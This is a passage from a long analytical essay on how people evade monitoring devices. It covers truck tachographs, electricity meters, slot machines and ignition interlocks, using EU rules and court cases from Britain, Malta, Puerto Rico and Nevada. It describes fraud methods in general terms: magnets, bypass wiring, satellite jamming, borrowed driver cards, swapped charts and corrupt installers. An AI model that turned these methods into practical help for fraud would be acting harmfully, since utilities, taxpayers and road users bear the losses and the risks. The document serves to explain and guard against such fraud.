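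The European Commission adopted the regulation in December 2009, but these requirements applied only from October 2012, and nobody had to replace a working digital tachograph. The Commission put the number of new commercial vehicles at about 400,000 a year, so up to 1.1 million more could have gone on the road with the older design between those dates. It expected the new design to make manipulation more complicated but not impossible.

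### Magnets near electricity meters

Meters have a similar weakness. Many measure current with a current transformer, a coil around an iron core that produces a small copy of the current flowing into the building. A strong magnet can saturate the core, which makes the copy too small. The metering chip then correctly multiplies the voltage by a false current value, and the meter sends the utility a reading that is too low.

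Meter manufacturers have the same two remedies as tachograph manufacturers. They can measure current with a component that has no magnetic core, such as a shunt resistor, or add a sensor that logs magnetic interference. Many modern meters have such a sensor. A log entry is more useful on a smart meter than on a truck, because the meter can send it to the utility without waiting for an inspection. Even some of Britain's older prepayment meters could report tampering attempts to the power company through the customer's smartcard, according to *Monitoring and Metering*. But a log entry doesn't show how much electricity the customer used while the magnet was there, so the utility has to estimate the bill.

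### What a second source adds

With a single sensor, one false reading is enough. With two independent sources, the attacker has to falsify both, and the false readings have to agree for as long as the deception lasts. Suppose the vehicle unit records a conflict whenever the two speeds differ by more than a tolerance:

$$|v_1 - v_2| > \tau$$

Here $v_1$ is the speed from the motion sensor, $v_2$ the speed from the other source and $\tau$ the tolerance. An attacker who controls only the motion sensor leaves $v_2$ close to the true speed, so the lowest $v_1$ that causes no conflict is about $\tau$ below the true speed. With a tolerance of 10 km/h, a truck doing 80 km/h could appear to be doing 70 km/h. It could not appear to be parked, so its driving time would still count.

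The tolerance can't be zero, because the readings differ even without tampering. Worn tyres change the distance a truck covers for each turn of the gearbox, and satellite readings become less reliable among tall buildings. A tight tolerance would produce false alarms, but loosening it would leave more room for cheating. Borio, Cano and Baldini (2018), in *Speed Consistency in the Smart Tachograph*, tested the EU's procedure for comparing the gearbox and satellite speeds on several hours of data. The two can also differ when both are accurate. When a truck is parked on a moving ferry, for example, its wheels are stationary but its satellite position changes. The tachograph has a setting that lets the driver declare the crossing.

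The smart tachograph made satellite positioning the standard second source of motion data. *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants, 2023), written for roadside and company inspectors, says that the first version keeps the satellite data in a secure box and protects the link from any external receiver to the vehicle unit. Nearby inspectors can also check by radio whether the tachograph has recorded a motion conflict or a sensor fault in the past ten days. With the 2012 design, they had to stop the truck and read the vehicle unit to find out.

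However, the satellite signal reaches the truck by open radio, and in the first version nothing proved where it came from. *Monitoring and Metering* discusses this weakness in the location tags that some offenders wear. A jammer can drown out the satellites, and a decoy can rebroadcast signals picked up in another place, so the receiver calculates that it is there. Governments used to be the main users of such equipment, but cheap software-controlled radios are making it more widely available.

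Version 2 of the smart tachograph, compulsory in new vehicles since August 2023, was supposed to address this with authenticated signals from Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. Each satellite broadcasts its navigation data with a short code computed from the data and a secret key, and broadcasts the key afterwards. The receiver checks that the key belongs to Galileo's official series, then recomputes the code to see whether it matches. A forger would have needed the key before it was public. Anyone can compute valid codes after that, so the receiver's clock has to be roughly right to tell whether a code arrived before the key was released.

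Galileo's authentication service was not operational by August 2023, so the first version 2 tachographs worked without it and needed a workshop visit to add it later. According to Eurowag's *Tachograph Forum organized by European Commission, DG MOVE* (2026), all vehicles newly registered from 24 December 2025 had to have the final version, with authentication. The EU's last deadline for replacing older tachographs in international trucks was in August 2025, so many of those trucks probably received a unit that still needed the upgrade. Trucks that work only within one country could keep their older tachographs.

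Authentication proves that Galileo produced the data, but it does not rule out a rebroadcast signal, which contains genuine Galileo data. A receiver has to detect the rebroadcast in some other way, such as by its delay. Jamming leaves no satellite data to authenticate or to compare with a motion sensor reading of zero. Version 2 transmits the time of the last authenticated position, which helps inspectors pick out a truck that has had none for hours. A tunnel or a covered depot can also cause a gap, though a tunnel's is usually shorter.

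The table gives the main steps in order.

| Weak point | Countermeasure | In new vehicles from | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable, by short-circuiting | Armoured cable | Mid-1990s | Interruptors hidden in the wiring |
| Cable and substitute sensors | Encryption and pairing | May 2006 | False movement at the genuine sensor |
| Sensor, by magnets or a simulated gearbox | Magnetic resistance and a second motion source | October 2012 | Reduced speeds, and second sources within the attacker's reach |
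| Choice of second source | Satellite positioning | June 2019 | Forged, rebroadcast or jammed satellite signals |
| Forged satellite signals | Galileo authentication | December 2025 | Rebroadcasting, jamming and alteration of the vehicle unit |

### When one place gives access to both sources

A haulage firm owns the whole truck, so it can reach the gearbox, the wiring and the satellite antenna. A second source of motion data still makes tampering harder if the firm needs separate equipment to falsify each source and has to coordinate the false readings. That advantage disappears when the firm can reach both sources from the same place.

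The truck's internal data network, which can supply the second motion reading, is one such place. The tachograph also sends its speed signal to other vehicle systems, such as automatic gear shifting. If the second reading comes from a system that depends on that signal, a false signal will produce a false second reading that matches it. Even when the readings start from different sensors, they may pass through wiring where a single hidden device can alter both.

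A satellite receiver avoids some of this. *Smart Tachograph Analysis of the new technical features*, a presentation by the tachograph manufacturer Intellic, describes a receiver that is either inside the vehicle unit, with only the antenna outside, or in a separate secured device with a sealed connection. Both arrangements make it harder to alter the satellite reading through the truck's ordinary wiring. But the sensor and satellite readings still meet in the vehicle unit, and someone who alters the part that compares them doesn't need to falsify either signal.

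trans.info's *Routine roadside check in Germany ends with €30,000 fine* describes tampering of roughly this kind. A truck first registered less than two weeks before the check had a concealed switch wired directly to the tachograph or its control unit. When police tested the switch, it made the tachograph show 0 km/h and record rest while the truck was moving. Inspectors had become suspicious of the driver's recorded hours, and power consumption measurements then indicated that somebody had altered the control unit. According to the police, the false standstill also switched off the anti-lock brakes, stability control and adaptive cruise control. A second motion reading taken from those systems might also have been false.

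The article doesn't give the tachograph's generation, the truck's country of registration, or how the switch got past any second source. A truck that new would have needed a smart tachograph if it was registered in the EU, but the haulage firm was Turkish. Losing the brakes' safety functions evidently did not deter whoever fitted the switch. Anderson had found the same in the 1990s, when many drivers of one type of truck disabled the tachograph's circuit even though the anti-lock brakes shared it.

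Software flaws can also give an attacker access to the vehicle unit. *Mandatory security software updates*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists two tachograph models, one from Stoneridge and one from Continental, with vulnerable software that workshops have had to replace since the summer of 2026. The list doesn't describe the flaws, which may be unrelated to motion data.

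A French case reported in 2026 shows that drivers are still using remote controls to hide their hours, about three decades after Anderson described the key fob. trans.info's *This lorry drove 634 km while tachograph showed only 301* reports that gendarmes stopped the truck at Saint-Jean-d'Angély in western France and found the 333 km discrepancy while reviewing its data. The driver handed over a remote control and admitted using it to conceal driving time. At 80 km/h, the missing distance would take about four hours to drive.

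The report does not identify the tachograph's generation or the part the remote control affected. If the truck was working internationally, the law required it to have a version 2 smart tachograph by August 2025. If it worked only within France, its tachograph could have been much older, with no second motion source. The case is good evidence that this kind of tampering continues, but weak evidence about whether anyone has beaten the newest design. The gendarmes caught the driver because the recorded distance was too short. British inspectors in the 1990s used the same method to catch drivers whose tachographs showed 600 km for the 800 km between Dundee and Southampton.

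## Going around a device that still works

Most of the drivers and haulage firms convicted of tachograph offences in Britain in the 1990s had not interfered with the equipment. Anderson reported figures from a UK Vehicle Inspectorate survey of 1,060 of these convictions. The last column below combines his separate percentages for drivers and operators (the haulage firms).

| What the offender exploited | Drivers (854) | Operators (206) | All (1,060) |
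|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 68% | 71% | 69% |
| Power supply, cable, sensor or seals | 25% | 21% | 24% |
| The instrument itself | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Radio-controlled devices | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

*Monitoring and Metering* rounds these to 70, 20, 6 and under 1 percent, which slightly understates how common interference with the supply was.

The procedural offences ranged from clumsy to well organised. A driver running late might put in a fresh paper chart and hide the old one. Others passed off a hitch-hiker as a relief driver, or gave their starting point as a village with a common name, such as La Hoya (Spain has 17), so that an inspector could not work out how far they had come. A few of these offences, such as changing the clock to invent a rest period, make the device record falsely. Most are bypasses, in which the regulated activity avoids the device while it keeps working.

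Convictions undercount offences that are hard to detect or prove. The survey has about 120 procedural convictions for every one involving a radio-controlled device. If procedural offences were 20 times as likely as device offences to end in a conviction, the real ratio would be about six to one. Nobody knows the true factor, but convictions seem to have missed a lot of tampering. When inspection stations closely examined the trucks of firms associated with persistent offenders, they found loose wiring, calibration faults or defective seals in 20 to 40 percent of them. Some of the seal damage may have been innocent, since steam cleaning often destroys seals.

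The survey could also understate procedural fraud. An alert officer can catch a driver with a hidden chart, but two drivers who collude carefully leave nothing suspicious in either cab. The survey is therefore good evidence that going around the device was common, but much weaker evidence that it made up seven offences in ten.

### Two drivers who swap trucks

Anderson's main example is a company with depots in Dundee and Southampton that sends one truck in each direction every day. The journey takes about ten hours, which is longer than one driver may legally drive day after day, so the company should have four drivers, but it has only two. They set out from opposite ends, meet at Penrith, swap trucks and put new paper charts into the tachographs. Each then drives the other's truck back to his own depot.

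If the two legs take equal time, each driver is at the wheel for five hours before the swap and five after. He keeps both charts but shows inspectors only one for each day.

| Day | What the Southampton driver does | The chart he shows |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | To Penrith and back, ten hours | Southampton to Penrith, five hours |
| Tuesday | To Penrith and back, ten hours | Penrith to Southampton, five hours |
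| Wednesday | To Penrith and back, ten hours | Southampton to Penrith, five hours |

The driver went home every night and drove twice the hours he could account for, but together the charts appear to show a legal week in which he spent every other night in Penrith. Each chart accurately records its journey, and both tachographs worked properly throughout. Because the deception depends on missing charts, examining the tachographs or their seals would not reveal it.

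An inspector could expose the swap by obtaining all the charts for both trucks. But the operator was usually complicit, and Anderson reports that when inspectors ordered a firm to produce its charts and supporting documents, its office often burned down under suspicious circumstances. The swap was even harder to detect in mainland Europe, because a driver might work from a depot in France on Monday, Belgium on Tuesday and the Netherlands on Wednesday.

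A digital driver card stays with the driver and adds up his hours in every truck with a digital tachograph, so it would show the two legs as ten hours if both trucks were digital. But a firm with one digital and one analogue truck could still split his hours between card and paper, as Anderson predicted. The driver would then only have to hide the paper chart. This is slightly safer for him than the old method, because he no longer has two charts that he might mix up when an inspector stops him.

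*Monitoring and Metering* puts the changeover to digital tachographs at 14 years, longer than a truck usually lasts. That figure may be too low, since the European Commission reports that 12 percent of the vehicles inspectors stopped at the roadside in 2021 and 2022 still had analogue tachographs. In Greece, 47 percent did.

Anderson also thought that some operators were fitting digital tachographs before they had to because the digital ones were easier to cheat. He pointed out that about 20 percent of the fleet had them by 2008, somewhat more than he would have expected. This isn't very persuasive, because at the Commission's average of 400,000 new vehicles a year, compulsory fitting alone should have produced nearly 1.9 million digital tachographs by the end of 2010, but there were about 1.5 million. Replacing a tachograph with a different type was also expensive. One vendor told Anderson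 in the late 1990s that it had made 19 replacement sales and 20,000 repairs in a year.

### Whose card is in the tachograph

Once both trucks have digital tachographs, a driver needs a second card to split his hours between them. Police estimate that driver cards account for about 40 percent of tachograph fraud. That estimate reached the European Commission informally, and it is hard to check or update because the EU's published totals still don't count card misuse separately.

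Some drivers obtain a second card of their own. The Commission considered it a major problem that a driver could easily declare a card lost or stolen and collect cards from several national authorities. Freedom of movement makes this easier, because a driver may have addresses in two countries. Anderson gives the example of a Jean Moulin of Toulouse who is also Jean Moulin of Antwerp.

The EU's remedy is TACHOnet, a messaging system through which national authorities can ask each other about a driver's cards. It holds information on which cards are valid and which ones drivers have reported lost or stolen. In 2011 Portugal and Denmark had not connected to it, and many countries that had connected could not supply the requested information in a significant number of cases. Lithuania, the worst, answered fewer than 70 percent of requests. A driver might also look like a different person if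 he left out his middle name in one country. Since March 2018, rules adopted by the European Commission (2016) have required every member state to follow common TACHOnet procedures and give both its card issuers and its inspectors access. Two years after that date, Anderson still thought the system didn't work very well.

Even a complete and accurate TACHOnet would not prevent drivers from using borrowed cards. The network can check that a card is valid and that its holder has no other, but not who put it in the tachograph. The Commission found that people who did not need their cards seemed quite willing to hand them over, and Anderson mentions borrowing from friends who usually drive vehicles under 3.5 tonnes. One suggestion in the Commission's consultation was to merge the driver card with the driving licence, apparently to save money or make better use of the equipment. This would probably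 also make people less willing to lend their cards.

A driver can hide many hours of driving by using someone else's card. The Deputy Traffic Commissioner for Scotland's *Decision for Lorraine Wade Transport Manager* describes a married couple who ran a haulage firm with a single truck, which the husband drove. On 30 occasions between June and September 2024, he used a relative's card to create false records that concealed 47 offences against the rules on driving and rest. Over 23 and 24 June he drove for 21 hours and 33 minutes, when the daily limit was ten hours.

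The vehicle unit had measured all of this driving correctly, but the record looked like two drivers taking turns, which is legal. A traffic examiner became suspicious of the quick changes between cards. The family had told him that the relative only drove locally, but on 23 occasions the relative's card was in the truck while it was in England or on the continent. The relative finally admitted that he had done none of the driving. Many of the sightings came from number-plate cameras, which identify a truck but not its driver, so their value as evidence depended on what the family had said about the relative's work.

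*Haulier faces licence revocation after director admitted tachograph fraud* (2026), a press release, describes another British case, in which a Somerset director drove on a former employee's card three times in the summer of 2025 and again in April 2026. Investigators analysed the firm's vehicle-unit data after receiving intelligence that its drivers were using a second card. The director was also the firm's transport manager, who is legally responsible for making sure drivers follow the rules. In the Scottish firm, the transport manager was the driver's wife, and the Deputy Traffic Commissioner for Scotland found that she had probably known what he was doing. An employer's duty to check its drivers' cards is a weak safeguard in firms this small.

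Roadside checks also uncover borrowed driver cards. Transport Online's *Eigen rijder noemt gebruik bestuurderskaart partner een vergissing, politie vermoedt fraude* (2026) reports that Dutch police checked 19 truck combinations at Delfgauw in November 2026 and found offences in 12. One owner-driver was using his partner's driver card. He called it a mistake, but the police suspect fraud.

A driver can also exploit the rule for broken cards, which allows 15 days of driving while waiting for a replacement. Drivers have an incentive to destroy a card that holds an awkward record, and Anderson thought occasional destruction would be hard to prosecute because static electricity ruins perhaps 1 percent of cards a year anyway. At that rate, and if failures are independent, only about one honest driver in a thousand would have cards fail in two different years out of five. Repeated failures are a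 good reason to investigate a driver, but they aren't proof, since about a thousand of every million honest drivers would have the same history.

### Electricity that never passes through the meter

If someone wires a second path around an electricity meter, part of the current takes that path, and the meter accurately measures the rest. With *b* as the share of the electricity that goes around,

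$$E_{\text{recorded}} = (1-b)\,E_{\text{used}}$$

If a home uses 10 kWh a day and diverts 60 percent of it around the meter, the meter records only 4 kWh. A more accurate meter would only measure those 4 kWh more precisely. Encryption would protect the reading on its way to the utility, and a magnetic sensor would detect no interference. The reading is also believable, because a small household that is careful with electricity might use the same amount.

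Some meters can detect some diversions, for example by comparing the current in the two supply wires. But electricity carried by a cable that branches off before the meter never passes through any part of it. Only a wiring inspection or a measurement elsewhere on the network can reveal such a cable.

A bypass defeats a prepayment meter too, because electricity keeps reaching the house through the bypass after the credit runs out. The customer then buys fewer tokens, and the utility can look for that drop. According to *Monitoring and Metering*, utilities compare the readings of a feeder meter, which might cover 30 houses, with the tokens sold to those houses. The comparison is noisy because customers hoard tokens and meter readers lie about when they took a reading. If each of the 30 houses uses 10 kWh a day, one home diverting 6 kWh causes a shortfall of only 2 percent. Anderson recommends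 treating such discrepancies as leads for investigators.

He also describes a bypass on a much larger scale. Any company can become a reseller of prepaid electricity and buy meters and a vending station on the open market. Crooked firms have used this to install their own meters in housing estates and tell the tenants to buy tokens from them instead of from the utility. The firms don't have to break a meter's encryption or open its case, because the meters work as designed and cut off tenants who don't pay.

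Anderson thinks most people won't cheat on this kind of system unless someone makes cheating seem easy and safe by industrialising it. If he is right, utilities should worry more about businesses that supply bypasses to many customers than about the occasional householder with a bypass switch.

### Second boards and machines outside the network

Some Italian gaming machines have a similar problem, a hidden second game board. L'Unione Sarda's *Villacidro, discovered slot machines with counterfeit double cards* describes three slot machines in a Sardinian bar that appeared to be in order and had their authorisations. Customs and monopolies officials found a second board at the bottom of each machine. It was a counterfeit that looked identical to the licensed board but had no connection to the state's network. L'Unione Sarda's *Olbia, seized four tampered gaming machines* describes four machines,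 each with an attached panel that hid a second board. No gaming tax was paid on the bets those boards took.

An operator can leave a slot machine's licensed board intact and add a hidden counterfeit board. While customers play on the counterfeit, the licensed board has no bets to report, so the central monitoring system receives accurate but incomplete data. Locks and switches on the licensed board's compartment are little help if the operator can fit the counterfeit elsewhere in the cabinet. Unusually low takings are one remaining clue, but a machine in a quiet bar has them too. Officials in Villacidro used databases to trace a company operating illegally in several parts of southern Sardinia.

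Other machines are never connected to the network, and in 2006 there may have been as many of these as connected ones. The central system can report that a known machine has stopped communicating, but it cannot detect one that was never registered. The authorities depend on bar inspections, complaints from the public and financial investigations to find those.

The Polizia di Stato's *Torino* (2019) reports that, in a case that began in Turin, police seized hundreds of machines across Italy that closely resembled slot machines but had neither authorisation nor a network connection. The suspects explained the missing connection by passing the machines off as medical devices for treating gambling addiction. A company based in the province of Reggio Calabria had developed them, and five people were under investigation.

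The machines differed from ordinary slot machines only in that they took tokens instead of coins. The tokens were supposedly free, but customers paid the venue for them and could change their winnings back into money. Police found that the machines did not guarantee the legal odds of winning and made addiction worse. No gaming tax was paid on them either. The scheme didn't require anyone to interfere with an approved device, because it relied on a claim that the rules for gaming machines didn't apply. An inspector who accepted the medical label would have had no reason to look for a network connection.

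### Drivers ordered to fit an interlock

The alcohol ignition interlock is a useful comparison because drivers have to fit it as a result of their own offence, usually at their own cost. It stops a car from starting until the driver gives a breath sample below a set alcohol level. A driver can avoid it by using another car or by never having it fitted. When California began requiring interlocks for convicted drunk drivers in four counties in 2010, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles found that fewer than half installed one. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 15 studies. Rearrests for drunk driving were typically about two-thirds lower among offenders with an interlock fitted than among comparable offenders without one, but the two groups reoffended at similar rates after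 the interlock was removed. Some of the reduction may reflect who agreed to install one, but its disappearance after removal suggests that the device restrained these drivers without changing their habits.

### Where the boundary was drawn

In all of these cases, regulators enforced a rule through a device, but the activity they were regulating could take place beyond the device's reach. Driving-hours law limits what a person does in every truck, but a paper chart covers one person in one truck. A utility wants to charge for everything a building uses, but it measures only what flows past one point. A court wants to control the driver, but an ignition interlock controls a car. Stronger seals and encryption would not have closed these gaps, because people could go around the device without breaking either.

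The driver card was an attempt to tie the record to the driver instead of the truck. In firms whose trucks were all digital, it made it harder to hide hours by swapping vehicles, because a driver could no longer conceal half his day by withholding a paper chart. But the system depended on drivers using their own cards, which the tachograph could not check.

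## Seals, workshops and corrupt insiders

A driver who uses a borrowed card doesn't need to touch the tachograph's seals. A corrupt mechanic may have to break them, but breaking seals and fitting new ones is part of his job. A truck can therefore leave his workshop with an altered sensor and valid seals.

### What an intact seal proves

An intact seal shows that nobody has opened the device since that seal was fitted, but only if people can't remove and refit the seal without a trace or replace it with a copy. The seal is no evidence that the device was in order when it was sealed.

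Broken seals are also ambiguous because some break by accident. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 trucks have a tampered tachograph, and that 5 percent of the other 980, or 49 trucks, have an accidentally broken seal. If half of the tampered trucks also have a broken seal, an inspection of the whole fleet will find 59 broken seals, 10 of them (17 percent) on tampered trucks. Of the 941 trucks with intact seals, 1.1 percent will have a tampered tachograph, about half the fleet's rate. But if workshop staff do most of the tampering, perhaps only 2 of the 20 tampered trucks will have a broken seal. The rate among trucks with intact seals is then 1.9 percent, barely below the fleet's 2 percent, so inspectors learn almost nothing from an intact seal.

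Crude tampering is easier to see. The Malta Independent's *Man Accused of tampering with electricity meter* (2005) describes a charge against a householder whose meter had broken seals, a scratched box and no recorded consumption. A court may still want expert evidence. MaltaToday's *Two acquitted over meter tampering* reports another Maltese case, in which the court noted that nobody had appointed an expert to establish whether anyone had tampered with the meter or stolen electricity as a result.

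### Europe's tachograph seals

The seals on a tachograph are meant to show whether anyone has disturbed the join between the motion sensor and the gearbox. In 2010 the EU's Joint Research Centre examined how well they worked, and the European Commission repeated the findings in its 2011 assessment. No EU rule set a minimum standard for seals, so their quality varied widely between countries. Some were fragile, which leads to false alarms, and some were easy to forge. Fake seals were sold openly online.

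Many inspectors also didn't know that the law did not require a seal on every part. Some exempt devices therefore carried unnecessary "seals" just to avoid fines. The Commission thought this made fraud harder to detect, presumably because inspectors saw so many different arrangements that they could not recognise a wrong one.

The Commission proposed asking Europe's standards bodies for a seal standard, and they produced EN 16882. The technical rules for the smart tachograph, in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799 and its amendments, require seals certified to this standard. Each seal has a unique number, which the workshop must record. This makes a forged seal less useful, because its number also has to match the record. The numbers do little to stop a corrupt workshop, which can fit a genuine seal and record its number correctly.

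### Who is allowed to open the tachograph

A workshop card gives a mechanic more power over the record than the driver or the haulage firm has. Besides pairing a new sensor, he can set the clock and the number of sensor pulses that the vehicle unit counts as one kilometre. If the sensor produces *k* pulses per kilometre and the mechanic enters *k′*, the unit turns a true speed *v* into

$$v_{\text{recorded}} = v\,\frac{k}{k'}$$

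If a dishonest workshop enters 8,800 instead of 8,000, a truck doing 88 km/h appears to be doing 80. The speed limiter would let the truck go 10 percent too fast, but the driving time would still count. To hide hours, the workshop would have to do something else, such as seal a sensor it knows has been altered.

The Commission wrote in 2011 that security was impossible without trusted workshops. The Joint Research Centre had estimated that about 30 percent of the government-approved workshops in the older, analogue network had been involved in fraud. Countries chose their digital tachograph workshops from that network and tried to leave out the dishonest ones, so the estimate does not apply to the digital workshops. Police and inspection bodies still questioned whether the chosen workshops were trustworthy.

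A workshop may also become less honest after it is approved. If it develops a close commercial relationship with a haulage firm, it could lose a good customer by refusing that firm a favour. When a haulage firm owns the workshop, the firm that gains from a false record also employs the person who seals the equipment. This problem seemed particularly pronounced in Germany, and EU law did not clearly regulate who could own a workshop.

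Inspectors need workshops too, because they often can't examine a suspicious truck thoroughly at the roadside. The Joint Research Centre described cases in France where police stopped trucks at night and found clear signs of fraud, but no workshop could examine the trucks until the next day. If the police did not immobilise a truck, its driver could remove the evidence overnight.

Auditors have trouble catching dishonest workshops, probably because staff do the work properly while an auditor is present. The Commission thought it more effective to have an inspector order a second calibration immediately after the first and compare the results. The Netherlands did this at random, calling the nearest inspector to carry out the second check. The Commission did not report how often the Dutch did this or what they found.

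Random second checks are well suited to catching workshops, because a corrupt workshop usually cheats more than once. If inspectors recheck a share *f* of all calibrations at random, the chance that they recheck at least one of *n* dishonest ones is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If inspectors recheck one calibration in 50, a workshop that falsifies one calibration has a 2 percent chance of having it rechecked. The chance that at least one falsified calibration is rechecked rises to 33 percent for a workshop that falsifies 20, and to 87 percent for one that falsifies 100. These figures assume that the workshop can't tell which jobs inspectors will choose. A recheck may also miss a defeat device that is switched off at the time.

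Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 introduced common audit requirements. Countries must audit every approved workshop's procedures at least every two years, and each year they must carry out unannounced technical audits at 10 percent or more of them. In a country that does only the minimum, a workshop can expect an unannounced technical audit about once a decade. The regulation requires countries to prevent conflicts of interest between workshops and haulage firms, but it does not ban haulage firms from calibrating their own vehicles. The Commission's 2011 assessment had listed such a ban among its measures.

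### Altered electricity meters in Malta

Enemalta, Malta's state electricity company, bought its smart meters from IBM and the Italian utility ENEL, and about 200,000 were in place by early 2014. Only Enemalta's own staff were allowed to work on them. MaltaToday's *Enemalta employees suspended over 1,000 tampered smart meters* dates the start of the fraud to November and December 2011 and says it "exploded" in 2012. It may have started earlier. MaltaToday's *Former Enemalta accounts chief acquitted of metre tampering as court overturns conviction* describes a trial over an altered meter that a technician had allegedly fitted in February 2011. A court overturned the householder's conviction on appeal.

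MaltaToday's *Enemalta customers paid up to €5,200 for tampered smart meters* reports the testimony of ten account holders. Several said that a middleman had heard them complain about their bills and offered "a solution". An Enemalta employee then came to change the meter. One middleman worked for Malta's Civil Protection Department, according to MaltaToday's *Meter tampering go-between handed tough sentence*.

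Most of the witnesses had paid between €1,200 and €2,000 for an altered meter. One had bargained the price down to €500, and another had paid €5,200 for a meter at his pastry shop and €1,600 for one at home. Some of the witnesses testified in exchange for a pardon, which gave them a reason to help the prosecution, but the court also had the meters as evidence.

*Man jailed two years for tampering with smart meters* (The Malta Independent, 2014) reports that one technician admitted tampering with about 250 meters. At €1,200 each, these would have brought in €300,000, though he presumably had to share it with middlemen. *Second Enemalta employee jailed over bribery* (MaltaToday) describes a meter fitter who admitted tampering with ten.

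#### Why nobody noticed

The altered meters recorded only part of the electricity customers used. Konrad Mizzi, the energy minister, announced the discovery in February 2014 and said ENEL had been impressed by the software involved. Later accounts describe physical tampering. Peter Grima, Enemalta's former chief technical officer, said in MaltaToday's *Smart meters were impenetrable, we didn’t believe otherwise* that installers had found a way to open the box around the meter's processor and reseal it without leaving visible traces. They may have opened the box to change the software.

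Grima said each meter had a switch that cut off the customer's supply if someone opened the case, and the supply could only be turned back on with a special programming tool. This did not stop Enemalta's own installers, who could say they were repairing or replacing the meter and ask for the supply to be restored. Only a small percentage of meters were connected to the central system at the time, so most could not send it an alarm. MaltaToday's *Smart meters’ safety features ‘inexistent’, Grima denies misleading NAO* later reported that the automatic cut-off had never existed, which Grima denied.

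Enemalta had a public warning almost two years before Mizzi's announcement. In April 2012 a Labour Party news site claimed that tampering was cutting some customers' bills by 75 percent. The Labour press reported a price of about €1,200 for the tampering, which matches the later testimony. Enemalta called the claims "untrue" and "impossible".

Malta's auditors examined the question that summer. The National Audit Office's *ARMS Ltd* (2012) explains that they did not independently verify what Enemalta and its billing company told them. Doing so would have meant hiring a specialist from abroad, which they thought would cost more than it was worth, even allowing that much of the rumoured theft might be exaggerated. According to MaltaToday, they concluded that the meters were robust and tamper-proof. But Enemalta's confidence came from its suppliers, who had convinced it that nobody could open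 the cases, so the audit added almost no independent evidence to the suppliers' assurances.

Enemalta was also doing little to look for theft. MaltaToday's *Enemalta chief officer denies claims of NAO inquiry derailment* reports that the utility had no active inspectors' unit and made no surprise inspections. It also wasn't comparing the electricity it sent out with the electricity it billed. Grima said this comparison was difficult in 2012 because actual readings came only every six months and the billing system was changing.

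#### How Enemalta and ENEL found the meters

Enemalta's breakthrough came from tip-offs, including reports that a middleman was offering low-reading meters. It received information in the summer of 2013 and found its first evidence in October. It then noticed a pattern in who had installed the suspicious meters and when they had been replaced or reinstalled, which pointed to particular installers even though each visit had looked like normal work.

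Enemalta sent some of the meters to ENEL, which at first found nothing wrong with them. According to Grima, ENEL was convinced that tampering was impossible until it opened the meters and examined them in its laboratory. An outside inspection of the seals would almost certainly have missed the tampering, even if Enemalta had checked every meter in the country.

Grima credited a detailed audit trail with exposing the installers, but MaltaToday reported that Enemalta had no audit trail in 2012. Both could be roughly right if records of the work existed but nobody was using them to look for fraud. Enemalta's chief executive said that detecting theft took three to six months, though in this case it took nearly two years.

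The usual figure of 1,000 altered meters is approximate. The Malta Independent (2014), covering the same press conference, gave 1,000 as the number tested. MaltaToday reported that 95 percent of tests on suspicious meters confirmed tampering, so the number altered was probably only slightly lower. The number of altered meters that Enemalta never suspected is more uncertain.

A thousand altered meters are only 0.5 percent of 200,000, while Enemalta put its non-technical losses at 10 percent. To cause all of that loss, customers with altered meters would have had to use at least 20 times as much electricity as average. Most of the loss must therefore have had other causes, such as bypasses, billing errors and altered meters that Enemalta had not found. MaltaToday's figure of €1 million per percentage point implies that the loss cost €10 million a year, but The Malta Independent reported €30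 million. The higher figure looks more plausible, since Malta's electricity sales were €329.8 million in 2020.

The National Audit Office's *Smart and RF meters’ contribution to more accurate and timely utilities billing* (2021) reports that unbilled electricity from theft and billing errors fell from 7.64 percent in 2009 to 1.42 percent in 2019. Catching the installers probably helped, but so did automatic readings and stricter debt collection. Insiders could also help customers steal in other ways. MaltaToday's *Former Enemalta engineer gets suspended sentence for tampering with meters* describes an engineer who helped businesses bypass their meters in 2014, the year the scandal became public.

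### Reprogrammed meters in Puerto Rico

The FBI had described a similar fraud before Malta's began. A utility in Puerto Rico asked the FBI for help with widespread power theft in 2009, and the bureau sent a confidential alert to the industry in May 2010. KrebsOnSecurity (2012), a security news site, obtained the alert and quoted it at length. Citing confidential sources, the FBI said it believed that utility employees and former employees of the meter's manufacturer were altering meters for cash and training others to do it. They charged $300 to $1,000 for a home and about $3,000 for a business.

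They used a port that lets technicians diagnose faults in the field. Nobody had to open or remove the meter, so a seal on the case was irrelevant. The meter kept sending readings, but the customer's bill typically fell by 50 to 75 percent. A customer with a bill of $150 a month would recover the cost in three months to a little over a year. The utility read the meters remotely, so its staff had little reason to visit.

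A spot check by the utility found that about 10 percent of meters had been altered. The FBI estimated that losses could reach $400 million a year. These figures are hard to reconcile. If 10 percent of customers have average consumption and underpay by 50 to 75 percent, the utility loses 5 to 7.5 percent of the revenue it is owed. To lose $400 million, it would have to be owed between $5.3 billion and $8 billion a year. KrebsOnSecurity inferred that the utility was the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority, which took in only around $4 billion a year. The altered meters may have belonged disproportionately to large customers, or the $400 million may have been a worst case.

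The 10 percent figure is also uncertain, because the quoted part of the alert doesn't describe how the utility chose the meters it checked. The evidence that insiders were selling alterations is stronger than the evidence about how many they sold.

### Two Nevada cases

Ron Harris worked for years as a technician for Nevada's casino regulator, the Gaming Control Board. He wrote a cheating program for the laptops that the Board's agents used to check slot machines, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*. When an agent connected a laptop to a machine, the program altered the machine to pay a jackpot after a player bet a particular sequence of coins. The agents did not know they were tampering with the machines, and more frequent inspections would have spread the program further.

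Unlike the Maltese customers, the casinos that owned these machines lost money from the tampering. Prosecutors traced at least $42,000 in illegal jackpots through tax forms, but nobody knew the full amount. By late 1994 Harris had also written a program that predicted the results of some games without any tampering. He and an accomplice used it in Atlantic City to win $100,000 at keno. Police arrested the accomplice at the casino before it paid out, and arrested Harris when he landed back in Las Vegas. The Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea* reports that Harris pleaded guilty to four counts of cheating.

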